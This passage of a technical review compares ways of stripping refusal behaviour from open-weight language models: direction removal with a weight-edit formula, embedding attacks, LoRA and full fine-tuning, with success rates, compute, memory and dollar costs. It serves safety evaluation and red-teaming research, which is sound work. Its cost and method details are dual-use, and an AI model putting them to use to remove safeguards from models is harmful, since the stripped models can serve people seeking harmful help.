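The projection can also cause side effects, because it shifts harmless requests slightly. In the example, the harmless average has a component of 2 along r, which the projection also sets to 0. Later versions of the method try to correct for this.

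To make the change permanent, the attacker edits the matrices that write into the activations so that they can no longer write anything along r:

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

Here rᵀ is r written as a row. The subtracted matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row, so the edit has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA addition with B = −r and A = rᵀW. LoRA finds its matrices through training, while direction removal calculates them from two averages and some multiplication. It needs forward passes to collect the activations, but no gradients, training run or example harmful answers.

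### How much refusal one edit removes

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested direction removal on Llama-3.1-8B without added defences, using three sets of harmful requests and HarmBench's judge. The attack success rate rose from 13% to 85% on the first set, from 5% to 97% on the second, and from 7% to 97% on the third, HarmBench. On the first set, it also rose for smaller models, from 15% to 68% for a Llama model with one billion parameters and from 6% to 93% for a Gemma model of about the same size.

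These figures are cumulative success rates. Kuo and colleagues edited one layer at a time, at each of three strengths, which gives 96 versions of a 32-layer model. They counted a request as broken if any version gave a harmful answer, so the 97% isn't a single model's success rate. To match it, an attacker might have to put each request to dozens of edited models and pick out the harmful answer.

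Searching this many configurations can make a weak attack look strong, just as repeated tries on a single model can. If 96 independent configurations each broke just 3% of requests, together they would break about 95%. The configurations are not independent, and some are much better than others, so the rate for a good single edit is probably well above 3%. Kuo and colleagues give no single-edit rate for the undefended model. On a version with one added defence, the configuration that did best on a separate set of requests broke 8% to 84% of the test requests, while the full search broke 73% to 96%.

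Arditi and colleagues tested single edits. Their edited Llama-2-7B had an attack success rate of 22.6% with the model's standard system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, and 79.9% without it. The higher figure is the relevant one for open-weight models because the attacker decides whether to include a system prompt.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) gives figures for larger and newer models. For each method, Young tried 100 settings and kept the edited model with the fewest refusals, within a limit on how far the edit could shift the probabilities of the answer's first token. The table shows the percentage of 972 harmful requests that each model still refused. The "refined" edit also removes one direction, but corrects for the average for harmless requests and preserves the scale of the weights.

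| Model | Before editing | Difference of means | Refined edit | Several directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 77% | 47% | 4% | 43% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 90% | 74% | 14% | 38% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 74% | 45% | 65% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89% | 90% | 40% | 68% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83% | 34% | 4% | 27% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84% | 68% | 65% | 42% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 56% | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 74% | 29% | 4% | 7% |

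The basic method left between 29% and 90% of the requests refused and did not reduce refusals on Gemma-4-31B, whereas the 96-configuration search had near-complete success. The cap on damage to the model explains part of the gap, since an attacker who accepts more damage can remove more refusals. The two studies also used different models and judges, and Young counted refusals rather than harmful answers. Each figure comes from one search, and repeated searches on smaller models had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, so small differences in the table are unreliable.

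Young tested whether newer models resist removal better than older ones, as some practitioners believe. Averaged over the direction-based methods, remaining refusals ranged from one point lower to 37 points higher in the newer release than in the older one. Only the rise for OLMo clearly exceeded the variation between searches. Gemma's average rise came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code, and on the other 772 requests the newer Gemma lost slightly more of its refusals than the older one. A model that resists one kind of edit may still be vulnerable to another. An optimised edit, which adjusts each matrix so that harmful requests produce outputs similar to those for harmless ones, left the newer Gemma refusing 0.6% of requests and the newer Qwen 40%.

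### One direction or several?

If refusal really depended on one direction, removing it accurately should remove all refusals. Several studies have found more than one.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions with gradients instead of averages. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they found whole regions of directions that control refusal, which they call cones. A cone contains every combination

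r = λ_1 b_1 + … + λ_n b_n, with no λ below zero

of n basic directions b_1 to b_n at right angles to each other. They found cones with up to five dimensions, and larger models supported more of them.

Directions at right angles can still influence each other, because removing one in an early layer may change how strongly the other appears later. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that could each be removed without changing how strongly the others appear at any layer. They found several, and removing any one of them prevented some refusals. On a Gemma model with two billion parameters, removing more of them together worked better, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-of-means direction. However, they generated the compliant answers for their search by removing the difference-of-means direction, and they acknowledge that using the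 same target answers throughout may have limited how distinct the mechanisms they found were.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models of seven to nine billion parameters, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete requests and requests beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own difference-of-means direction. In the Gemma model, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. At a similarity of 0.5, removing one direction from a vector that points along the other leaves 87% of the vector's length. As this suggests, a direction taken from one kind of refusal transferred poorly. In 27 of 33 tests, it reversed fewer than a quarter of the refusals in a mixed test set.

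A single direction calculated from all 11 kinds of refusal together reversed between 70% and 87% of refusals. When Joad and colleagues broke the activations down into simpler features, they found a core that many kinds of refusal shared and a longer list of features specific to one style or subject. Refusal can therefore involve many directions, even though one well-chosen direction is enough to remove most refusals.

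Young's results are consistent with this. Removing several directions left fewer refusals than the basic method on all eight models in the table, but the refined edit, which removes only one direction, left even fewer on six of them. The basic method's main weakness on these models therefore seems to be how it estimates and removes the direction, more than how many directions it removes. Olmo-3.1-32B is the clearest exception. Young also lists explanations that don't involve extra directions: later layers may compensate for the edit, or the model's architecture may let part of the deleted direction back in.

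Removing refusals may not remove a model's ability to recognise a harmful request. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal in place. Kuo and colleagues, however, studied an edited one-billion-parameter Llama model and found that the harmfulness distinction faded as it answered. The activations for requests it no longer refused moved towards those for harmless requests, and it refused every request whose activations stayed distinct. Both findings may be correct, because Zhao and colleagues took the harmfulness signal from the request itself, while Kuo and colleagues saw the shift after 128 tokens of output.

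## What does each attack cost in computation, memory and data?

Schwinn and colleagues concluded that embedding attacks need less computation than fine-tuning, because a universal attack needed nine iterations to match a model that they had fine-tuned for 50 steps. But the computation in an iteration depends on how many requests it processes and how long they are. One iteration might process a single request of 50 tokens and another a hundred requests of 500 tokens, so testing the claim requires measuring both methods in a common unit.

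### Counting operations

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares jailbreaks in FLOPs because the count doesn't depend on the GPU or the software, whereas running time can vary by orders of magnitude with both. The paper covers only attacks that change the wording of a prompt, but its counting method also works for embedding attacks and fine-tuning.

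For a model with N weights and a text of L tokens,

forward pass ≈ 2NL FLOPs

because each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. A full backward pass costs about twice as much, so one step of full fine-tuning costs about 6NL.

The backward pass costs more because it does two jobs at every weight matrix. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a technical article from an AI company, sets out the count. Take a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which turns an input x into an output y = Wx. The forward pass needs 4,096², or about 16.8 million, paired multiplications and additions. On the way back, the computer receives the gradient for y and calculates

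gradient for x = Wᵀ × (gradient for y)

gradient for W = (gradient for y) × xᵀ

The gradient for x goes on to the earlier layers, and the gradient for W determines how to change the weights. Computing each gradient takes another 16.8 million pairs.

Freezing the weights removes the need to compute the gradient for W, which halves the backward pass and reduces the total from 6NL to about 4NL. LoRA still needs gradients for its two thin matrices. With eight columns in one and eight rows in the other, running and training them adds about 0.2 million pairs to the remaining 33.6 million, or 0.6%. An embedding attack avoids this extra work because it only has to carry the gradient for x back to the input. LoRA and an embedding attack therefore need almost the same computation per token, about two thirds as much as full fine-tuning.

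These formulas leave out the operations that compare tokens with one another, which add much computation for long texts but little for the short texts used in most attacks.

A 7B-class Llama model has 6.738 billion weights, according to *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design* (2025). For each token, a forward pass therefore takes 13.5 billion FLOPs, a training step with frozen weights takes 27 billion, and a full fine-tuning step takes 40 billion.

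An individual embedding attack works on a short text. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured average lengths of 80 to 120 tokens for a harmful request plus a 20-token attack string. At 100 tokens, one step of an embedding attack takes about 2.7 TFLOPs (trillion FLOPs). Schwinn and colleagues needed nine steps on average, or about 24 TFLOPs. Their full runs had 200 steps, or about 540 TFLOPs. For the two models with circuit breaking, they allowed 2,000 steps, or 5,400 TFLOPs.

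The word-level attack GCG needs far more computation per step than an embedding attack. In the version that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested, each GCG step runs the model on 128 candidate strings and calculates one gradient, which they count as three forward passes. The total is 131 forward passes, compared with the equivalent of two for an embedding step, so one GCG step takes as much computation as about 65 embedding steps. Schwinn and colleagues measured GCG as about 1,100 times slower, so most of the remaining difference probably comes from GCG taking more steps.

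Operation counts are an imprecise guide to running time. If the average of about 1.2 seconds per request covers nine steps, the GPU was performing about 20 TFLOPs a second, while the A100 GPUs in that study have a rated peak of 312 TFLOPs a second at 16-bit precision. A single short text is too little work to use such a GPU fully. Fine-tuning usually processes several examples together and so uses the GPU more fully, which means a comparison in FLOPs may understate the GPU time an individual attack takes relative to fine-tuning.

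Attacks also need more computation on larger models. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG needed 20 times as much computation to succeed on half of the requests with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as with a 0.5-billion-parameter one. By their count, the larger model has 15 times as many parameters, so most of the increase comes from N, the parameter count in the formula. The larger model did need somewhat more attack steps, but better resistance explains little of the increase.

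### Memory for a seven-billion-parameter model

Memory determines which GPU an attacker needs. Training must store the weights, their gradients and the activations from the forward pass, which are needed for the backward pass. The popular Adam optimiser also stores two running averages for each trained parameter.

The table gives the memory required in gigabytes, excluding activations. Each stored number takes two bytes unless marked otherwise. *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design* gives the figures for the weights and for Adam, and *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) gives those for 4-bit weights and LoRA's added matrices. The remaining figures were calculated by multiplication.

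| Method | Weights | Gradients | Optimiser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 13.5 | 13.5 | 27.0 | 53.9 |
| LoRA | 13.5 | under 0.1 | 0.1 | 13.6 |
| QLoRA, 4-bit weights | 5.1 | under 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| Embedding attack | 13.5 | almost 0 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Embedding attack, 4-bit weights | 5.0 | almost 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

The embedding attack trains 81,920 numbers if it uses 20 vectors, and their gradients take up less than 0.2 MB. It stores no optimiser state because it uses signed gradient steps, which need no running averages.

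Full fine-tuning often needs more memory than the table shows, because many setups store each of the optimiser's numbers in four bytes and also keep a four-byte copy of each weight. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) counts 16 bytes per weight in such a setup, or about 100 GB for this model. *Full Parameter Fine-tuning for Large Language Models with Limited Resources* (2023) measured 102 GB including activations, with the optimiser taking up 74% of the total. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent cut the total to 52 GB.

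The memory needed for activations depends on the length and number of texts. *Scalable Parameter and Memory Efficient Pretraining for LLM* (2025) estimates 24 GB for one text of 2,048 tokens. The requirement grows at least in proportion to length, so a 100-token text should need at most 1.2 GB. LoRA doesn't avoid this memory use. Raschka, who writes about building language models, points out that the gradient still has to travel back through the network to reach matrices in the early layers. In an embedding attack it has to travel even further, to the input.

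An attacker who is short of memory can discard most activations and recompute them during the backward pass, a technique called gradient checkpointing. Dettmers and colleagues report that it cut the memory for LoRA's input gradients from 567 MB to an average of 18 MB per text. Recomputing the activations requires roughly one extra forward pass, which raises the computation for a step with frozen weights from 4NL to about 6NL. The technique applies equally to embedding attacks.

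When the texts are short and the weights are frozen, the model itself takes up most of the memory. *QEFT* (2024) measured several fine-tuning methods and found the same. 16-bit LoRA needed the most memory because it stores the model at the highest precision. The precision of the stored weights therefore affects memory use much more than whether the attacker trains a LoRA or a set of input vectors. For a model with 65 billion parameters, Dettmers and colleagues report that ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning needs over 780 GB, while QLoRA needs under 48 GB and fits on one professional GPU.

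Schwinn and colleagues nevertheless report that the embedding attack needed "significantly less memory" than fine-tuning, with "25%" in brackets. They don't explain whether this means 25% of the memory or 25% less. The first reading would fit a comparison with full fine-tuning, since 13.5 GB is about a quarter of the 53.9 GB in the table, but they used QLoRA with 8-bit weights, which take about 6.7 GB.

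If they ran the attack on 16-bit weights, it needed at least 13.5 GB of memory. If that was a quarter of what their fine-tuning needed, the fine-tuning would have taken at least 54 GB, more than the 40 GB on each of their GPUs. With 8-bit weights, it would have taken at least 27 GB, about 20 GB of it for activations, which is possible with long conversations and no checkpointing. A saving of 25% requires only that fine-tuning took about 9 GB with 8-bit weights or 18 GB with 16-bit weights, so "25% less" is the likelier reading. Under either reading, most of the gap would come from how they set up the fine-tuning, since the two methods need nearly the same memory for texts of the same length and weights of the same precision.

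### Nine iterations against 50 steps

Both methods in this comparison freeze the weights, so they use almost the same amount of computation per token. The difference in their total computation therefore depends on how many examples each uses and how long those examples are.

Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned for 50 steps on a set of 100 conversations, with 10 examples "per device" at each step. They had four GPUs, so the run processed 500 examples if it used one of them and 2,000 if it used all four.

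The universal attack was trained on half of HarmBench's standard requests, about 100. The paper doesn't give a batch size, but its formula averages the loss over all the training requests, so each iteration covered the whole set if the formula was implemented literally.

The preprint also suggests that each iteration was a full pass through the training data, though this is an inference from one remark. Some universal attacks worked better on new requests when Schwinn and colleagues trained them on less data, which they attribute to the smaller number of optimisation steps. Yet they list the same 200 iterations for all these experiments. Less data would mean fewer steps if each iteration went through the whole set in several batches, with one update per batch.

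The table shows how many examples the attack processed under each reading.

| Universal embedding attack | Iterations | Full pass each time | Batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published version, level with fine-tuning | 9 | 900 | 90 |
| Published version, above fine-tuning | 20 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Preprint, level with fine-tuning | 30 | 3,900 | 300 |
| Preprint, above fine-tuning | 90 | 11,700 | 900 |

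The published attack processed 90 examples if it used batches of 10, or 900 if it used full passes. Fine-tuning processed at least 500 by the lower count and 2,000 by the higher. The attack therefore processed anywhere from 22 times fewer examples than fine-tuning to 1.8 times as many, depending on two details that the paper does not specify. In the preprint, where the training set had 130 requests, the attack with full passes processed more examples than fine-tuning by either count.

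The attack probably took less computation than fine-tuning once the length of the examples is counted. Each of its examples consists of a request, the extra vectors and a short target, about 100 tokens in all, whereas the fine-tuning examples were recorded conversations. Even at 900 against fine-tuning's 500, the attack took less computation if the conversations were more than 1.8 times as long as its examples. If the conversations averaged 500 tokens, fine-tuning took about 6,700 TFLOPs and the attack about 2,400.

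The comparison also favours the attack because Schwinn and colleagues report the iteration at which the attack caught up with fine-tuning, but give fine-tuning's result only after all 50 steps. Fine-tuning may have removed most of the model's refusals much earlier. Both versions of the paper give the same success rate for fine-tuning, 88.8%, although the test requests and the method of judging answers changed between them. That could be a coincidence, but the iteration counts depend on this figure.

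The claim that the attack needs less computation is plausible for the published version, but comparing nine with 50 doesn't establish it. At a realistic speed, either method takes minutes on one GPU.

### Passes through the model

Che and colleagues provide a second comparison, and it points the other way. They counted how many forward and backward passes each of their attacks used on models derived from Llama-3-8B:

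| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| Prompt rewriting by a second model | 1,920 | 0 |
| Embedding attack | 600 | 600 |
| Removing the least important weights | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA or full | 1–16 | 1–16 |

By this measure, the embedding attack used at least 37 times as many passes as fine-tuning. However, Che and colleagues warn that passes didn't all take the same number of FLOPs, because the texts differed in length. The batches may have differed too.

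On the models trained to refuse, Che and colleagues ran LoRA fine-tuning in batches of eight examples of up to 512 tokens each, so 16 steps processed up to 65,536 tokens. They don't give the batch size for the embedding attack, which made 600 passes. If each pass handled one 100-token prompt, the embedding attack processed 60,000 tokens and took about as much computation as the fine-tuning. If each pass handled eight such prompts, it processed 480,000 tokens and took about seven times as much.

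The range of 1 to 16 also leaves out the fine-tuning runs of 25 and 50 steps that they list for models that had "unlearned" hazardous biology. Every run on the models trained to refuse took between 2 and 16 steps.

Their embedding attack also differed from the 2024 version. It had to work on any prompt, and they limited how far the vectors could move, which may have made the search slower. Their 600 passes therefore don't contradict the nine iterations of Schwinn and colleagues. Both studies support the conclusion that either attack needs much less computation than GCG, but they don't settle which of the two needs less, because that depends more on batch sizes and lengths than on the method.

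### Data and tuning

An individual embedding attack needs only the request and a target opening as data, with no harmful answer to learn from. Schwinn and colleagues fitted the universal attack in the same comparison to about 100 requests with their targets, so their statement that the attack requires no training data isn't true of that version. In the preprint, they say more carefully that the attack needs no examples of toxic behaviour and can work from a single harmful instruction.

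Fine-tuning needs a small number of requests with answers. Che and colleagues used 16 to 64 harmful examples on models trained to refuse, and ten examples were enough for Qi and colleagues, even when none contained a harmful answer. Direction removal needs only requests, without answers.

Writing or finding this much data might take an afternoon, so an embedding attack saves only a little work. It would save more if an attacker wanted a model to comply on a specialised subject for which compliant answers were hard to find.

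Tuning an attack can take more resources than running it. The simplest case is an embedding attack on an ordinary model. Schwinn and colleagues used one step size for all experiments and took their starting values from earlier work on GCG. For models with circuit breaking, they used longer runs and different starting values, which gave better answers. They didn't optimise those starting values because their first choice already succeeded on every request.

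An attacker using the universal attack also has to decide when to stop. In the preprint, Schwinn and colleagues found that the final vectors were less successful than earlier ones in every setting where they tested on new requests. In the worst case on Llama-2, the final vectors worked on 67% of the new requests, although the attack had worked on 99% of them at least once during the run. An attacker who wants one good set of vectors therefore has to test several sets.

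Fine-tuning has more settings, including the learning rate, the number of steps and, for LoRA, the size of the added matrices. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate depended little on the size of those matrices, and fitted a simple formula that predicts the best rate across 14 Llama and Qwen models. That work used ordinary training data, but it shortens the search for workable settings.

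Of the attacks, direction removal needs the least computation for its core steps, but its search may be the longest. Collecting activations from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests of 100 tokens each requires only forward passes, which take about 270 TFLOPs. Editing the matrices takes about four operations per edited weight, or at most 27 billion FLOPs for the whole model, which is no more than LoRA training uses to process one token.

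The attacker then has to test whether the edit worked. Running 100 test requests through the model and generating 100 tokens for each takes another 270 TFLOPs. Young tried 100 settings for each method, and at that rate the tests alone would take 27,000 TFLOPs per method, about four times as much as the fine-tuning run estimated above. Fine-tuning needs the same repeated tests if the attacker tries many settings. An attacker who wants to keep the model useful has to measure that too, and a benchmark with hundreds of questions adds computation to every trial.

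### When a one-off cost pays off

An individual embedding attack needs new computation for every request. Fine-tuning, direction removal and the universal attack are run once, and later requests need almost no extra computation. Twenty universal vectors lengthen each prompt by 20 tokens, which adds about 0.3 TFLOPs.

If the one-off cost is C and the cost per request is c, the one-off method becomes cheaper after

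n = C / c

requests. The table works this out for the 7B model. It compares each one-off method with nine-step individual attacks at 24 TFLOPs each and with full 200-step runs at 540 TFLOPs each. The number of requests is rounded up.

| One-off method | Cost (TFLOPs) | Break-even, nine steps | Break-even, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction removal, one edit | 270 | 12 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning, 16 examples of 512 tokens | 330 | 14 | 1 |
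| Universal attack, nine passes over 100 requests | 2,400 | 100 | 5 |
| LoRA, 500 examples of 500 tokens | 6,700 | 278 | 13 |

In the nine-step column, the universal attack takes the same computation as individual attacks at 100 requests, because nine full passes over 100 requests are as much work as 100 individual attacks of nine steps each.

The individual attack takes the least computation for someone with a handful of questions, if nine steps are enough. But nine steps is the average needed to obtain a compliant opening, and a useful answer doesn't always follow. If only a share s of the attacks succeed, the computation per success is c/s. At the 39% success rate that Li and colleagues measured on Llama-2, nine-step attacks would take about 62 TFLOPs per success, and their total computation would match that of the small fine-tuning run after six successful answers instead of 14. A fair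 comparison would also count failures after fine-tuning, which would raise the number of answers needed to match.

Tuning direction removal raises its break-even point further, to about 1,100 nine-step attacks if the tests add 27,000 TFLOPs. But someone else may already have done this computation. Anyone who downloads one of the thousands of published models without safeguards has no one-off computation to do.

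All these attacks need resources of the same order as ordinary use. Generating a 500-token answer with the 7B model takes about 7 TFLOPs without any attack, so the small fine-tuning run takes as much computation as about 50 answers.

### What it costs in money

The documented prices date from October 2023 and are already low. OpenAI charged less than $0.20 for the training run on its servers in Qi and colleagues' ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lermen and colleagues used one GPU and a budget of under $200 per model for their work on Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is the charge for a training run on a provider's servers and the second is a budget for work on a single GPU.

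The FLOP counts give an independent cost estimate, assuming a GPU that rents for $2 an hour and sustains only 20 TFLOPs a second, the low speed implied by the timings for individual attacks. The LoRA run of 6,700 TFLOPs would take under six minutes and cost about 19 cents. The same run on a 70B model would cost about $2. Trying 100 settings on the 7B model, with 100 test requests for each, would take just under ten hours and cost about $20.

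A nine-step individual attack would cost less than a tenth of a cent at the same rate. For comparison, Ehghaghi and colleagues needed 3 to 10 GPU-hours to run ten steps of GCG on each of 200 requests, which would cost 3 to 10 cents per request at $2 an hour.

An attacker may not need to rent hardware. The memory table implies that a gaming GPU with 8 GB can hold a 7B model with 4-bit weights and still have room for LoRA training or an embedding attack, if the texts are short. Dettmers and colleagues trained a 33B chatbot on a single consumer GPU in under 12 hours. That was a complete instruction-tuning run, which is much longer than an attack on refusals needs to be. All of these runs cost far less than the millions of dollars that Wallace and colleagues assumed for capability training.

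Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defence that can't stop attacks entirely can still succeed by making them too expensive for realistic attackers. A defence would have to multiply the cost of a 19-cent fine-tuning run by 100,000 to raise it to $19,000. Schwinn and colleagues allowed ten times as many steps when attacking models defended by circuit breaking.

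## Which attack removes refusals more fully, and does the model stay capable?

Two studies tested both fine-tuning and embedding attacks and reached opposite rankings. Schwinn and colleagues found a universal embedding attack slightly more successful than fine-tuning on one model. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models and found the most harmful attacks were forms of fine-tuning, while the embedding attack had a comparatively mild effect on models with seven to eight billion parameters. The larger study provides better evidence, although it gave the embedding attack less chance to succeed. Fine-tuning can leave most of a model's ability intact, but an attacker who optimises only for compliance can destroy much of it.

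### The comparison on Llama-2-7B

In the published version of their study, Schwinn and colleagues tested both attacks on half of HarmBench's standard requests and scored the responses with HarmBench's judge. Fine-tuning had an attack success rate of 88.8%. The universal embedding attack, fitted to the other half of the requests, reached 91.6% after 20 iterations.

In the preprint, Schwinn and colleagues used a different set of 520 requests and counted successes by phrase matching. They fitted the embedding attack to 130 of them and tested it on the other 390, where its success rate reached 93.6% after 90 iterations. Fine-tuning's success rate was again 88.8%.

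The published gap of 2.8 percentage points amounts to about three requests out of roughly 100, and chance alone typically shifts a rate near 90% by about three points in a sample of that size. The preprint's gap of 4.8 points on 390 requests is less likely to be chance, but its fine-tuning rate of 88.8% is not possible with one answer per request, since 346 successes would give 88.7% and 347 would give 89.0%. The embedding attack's 93.6% matches 365 successes out of 390. The fine-tuning rate would match 231 out of 260 or 462 out of 520, so the two attacks may not have been measured on the same test.

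The comparison also includes only one fine-tuning setup, and fine-tuning can probably achieve more than 88.8%. Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all refusals from a Llama 2 model ten times larger, though they counted refusals rather than harmful answers.

Schwinn and colleagues also report that Llama-2's answers were more toxic under the embedding attack than after fine-tuning. The toxicity score mostly reflects explicit language, so a higher score doesn't mean the answers were more useful to a criminal. They don't state whether the fine-tuned model was given a compliant opening, as the model under the embedding attack was.

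### One experiment, two rankings

Counting successes differently can reverse the result. The table gives the preprint's success rates for universal attacks on Llama-2-7B, all measured on the same 390 new requests. The columns show how many extra vectors the attack added to the input.

| Counting method | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at any check during the attack | 98.5% | 100% | 99.0% |
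| Success with the final vectors | 89.7% | 89.0% | 66.9% |

Every version of the embedding attack scores higher than fine-tuning's 88.8% on the cumulative count in the first row. On the second row's count, two versions are level with fine-tuning and the third is 22 points lower.

The rate for the final vectors is closer to what an attacker gets by running the attack once and reusing the result. To obtain the cumulative rate, the attacker would have to keep every intermediate set of vectors, try each request with up to 20 of them and pick out the harmful answer. Stopping at the right iteration also helps, since the 93.6% at iteration 90 is higher than any rate in the second row.

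In the published version, Schwinn and colleagues report cumulative rates unless they state otherwise, and they don't say how they counted the 91.6%. If that figure is cumulative, it overstates what a single set of vectors can do compared with a single fine-tuned model.

### Nine attacks on 21 models

TamperBench, a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, covers far more models. Its main comparison has 16 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters, and five versions of Llama-3-8B with added defences. Some of the 16 are base models and others were trained further after pretraining.

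Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model, and the ninth is an embedding attack. Two of the eight use harmless text, to measure how much safety a developer might lose by accident. Three use harmful examples: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and full fine-tuning on a French translation. The other three are versions of jailbreak-tuning. In the current version of the benchmark, the deliberate fine-tuning attacks train only on harmful examples.

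For each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different settings. From the trials in which the model lost no more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro accuracy, they kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score. A model that starts at 59%, for example, has to stay above about 53%.

The strongest form of jailbreak-tuning scored a mean of 0.84, compared with 0.82 for full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA. Every model, including the five with added defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

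The ranking among the fine-tuning attacks is less certain than their lead over the other attacks. In an earlier version of the benchmark, LoRA equalled or beat full fine-tuning on 14 of the 21 models, while preserving ability at least about as well. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the strongest attack in that version too, even though only 2% of its training examples were harmful. Fine-tuning in French was about as harmful as fine-tuning in English.

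A high score after an attack doesn't always mean the attack removed many refusals. In the earlier version, Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.89, one of the highest scores, but it had scored 0.65 before the attack.

Hossain and colleagues also report the parts of the score separately. Across the deliberate attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct still refused about 10% of requests on average, and its answers averaged 4.82 out of 5 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness. That refusal rate is consistent with the 88.8% success rate for fine-tuning on Llama-2, so the two studies' results seem roughly consistent on how many refusals fine-tuning removes and differ mainly on the embedding attack.

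### Eleven attacks on versions of Llama-3-8B

A third set of results comes from Che and colleagues, who tested nine models derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight had been trained to refuse harmful requests, most with extra training for robustness. The ninth had already been fine-tuned to comply with everything. The researchers used five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model, including an embedding attack, LoRA and full fine-tuning. All the attacks were universal, and the researchers scored them with StrongREJECT.

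All the safety-trained models were vulnerable to tampering, and fine-tuning tended to succeed more than attacks that changed only the prompt. That result doesn't rank fine-tuning against the embedding attack, which is also a form of tampering. In a parallel experiment, Che and colleagues attacked models trained to forget hazardous biology, and fine-tuning was especially effective at recovering the knowledge. This gives some indirect evidence, but recovering suppressed knowledge is a different task from removing refusals.

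The study also tested whether different attacks exploit the same weaknesses. Across 65 models trained to forget, the embedding attack tended to work better on models where prompt attacks also worked better, while LoRA and full fine-tuning on harmful material followed a different pattern. A model that resists embedding attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to fine-tuning, so the ranking of the attacks could differ between models.

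The corresponding evidence on refusals is weaker. Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns explained 96% of the variation in jailbreak success across nine models, but this is less impressive than it sounds because nine models can vary in at most eight independent ways. They found no clear correlation between tampering and prompt attacks on these models, but tampering results correlated well with a proprietary attack that works over several turns of conversation. Both findings need a larger sample, because with nine models a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to pass the usual significance test.

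Direction removal is hard to rank because neither study includes it in its main set of attacks. After Young's refined edit, eight larger models still refused between 4% and 65% of requests, compared with about 10% for the tampered Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The models and requests differ, but direction removal appears less consistent than fine-tuning.

### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement is partly due to the choice of models. When Li and colleagues re-ran the embedding attack, it did worse on newer models than on Llama-2-7B. But even on Llama-2, its success rate was far lower than in 2024, so differences in testing and scoring must matter too.

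Universal attacks have a harder task than individual ones, but in the preprint they didn't do consistently worse on the requests used to fit the vectors. On Llama-2, individual attacks succeeded on 54% to 69% of requests when Schwinn and colleagues counted only the first answer with a compliant opening, while the final universal vectors succeeded on 79% to 96%. On Vicuna, individual attacks did better, succeeding on 93% to 94% of requests, compared with 71% to 87% for universal ones. Hossain and colleagues don't specify which kind they used, so it's unclear from their paper whether this affected the result.

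The choice of judge has a larger effect. A model that gave a mediocre answer to every request could have an attack success rate of 100% under HarmBench's judge but a StrongREJECT score of 0.5. An embedding attack that produces many vague answers could therefore look stronger in the study that uses HarmBench's judge than in the one that uses StrongREJECT.

Phrase matching, which Schwinn and colleagues used in the preprint, can also make an attack look weaker than it is. On Mistral-7B, universal attacks stalled at a 97.7% success rate however many vectors they used, and most attacks failed on the same 12 of the 520 requests. Eleven were about illegal drugs and one was about avoiding taxes legally. All 12 contain the letters "legal". If the list of refusal phrases included a word with those letters, any answer that repeated the request would have counted as a refusal, so the model may have complied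 with all 12.

Even two versions of StrongREJECT give different scores. Hossain and colleagues scored their models once with a general language model following written criteria and once with a smaller model trained for the task. Switching from the first to the second lowered the average score under deliberate attacks from 0.84 to 0.72 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 0.76 to 0.65 for Qwen3-0.6B-Base. These shifts are about four times as large as the gap between jailbreak-tuning and LoRA. The main comparisons between base models and their post-trained versions still came out the same way with both scoring models.

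Both studies also select the best of many attempts. TamperBench keeps one configuration for the whole test, whereas a cumulative success rate counts a request as a success if any attempt works on it. If two sets of vectors each work on a different half of the requests, the cumulative success rate is 100%, but the best single set achieves only 50%. This difference in selection alone could explain much of the embedding attack's apparent advantage in 2024.

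Each study also tuned the attack that performed better more extensively. Schwinn and colleagues tried one fine-tuning setup but followed the embedding attack through many iterations. Hossain and colleagues searched 40 configurations for each fine-tuning attack but used one fixed configuration from earlier work for the embedding attack, because each run took seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning attack.

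Searching over configurations raises the reported score even when no configuration is better than another. If the scores of 40 equally good configurations vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best will score about 0.04 above the average. Real configurations differ in quality, so the gain from searching was probably larger. TamperBench did not run such a search for the embedding attack, and the stronger design by Li and colleagues suggests that tuning would have raised its score.

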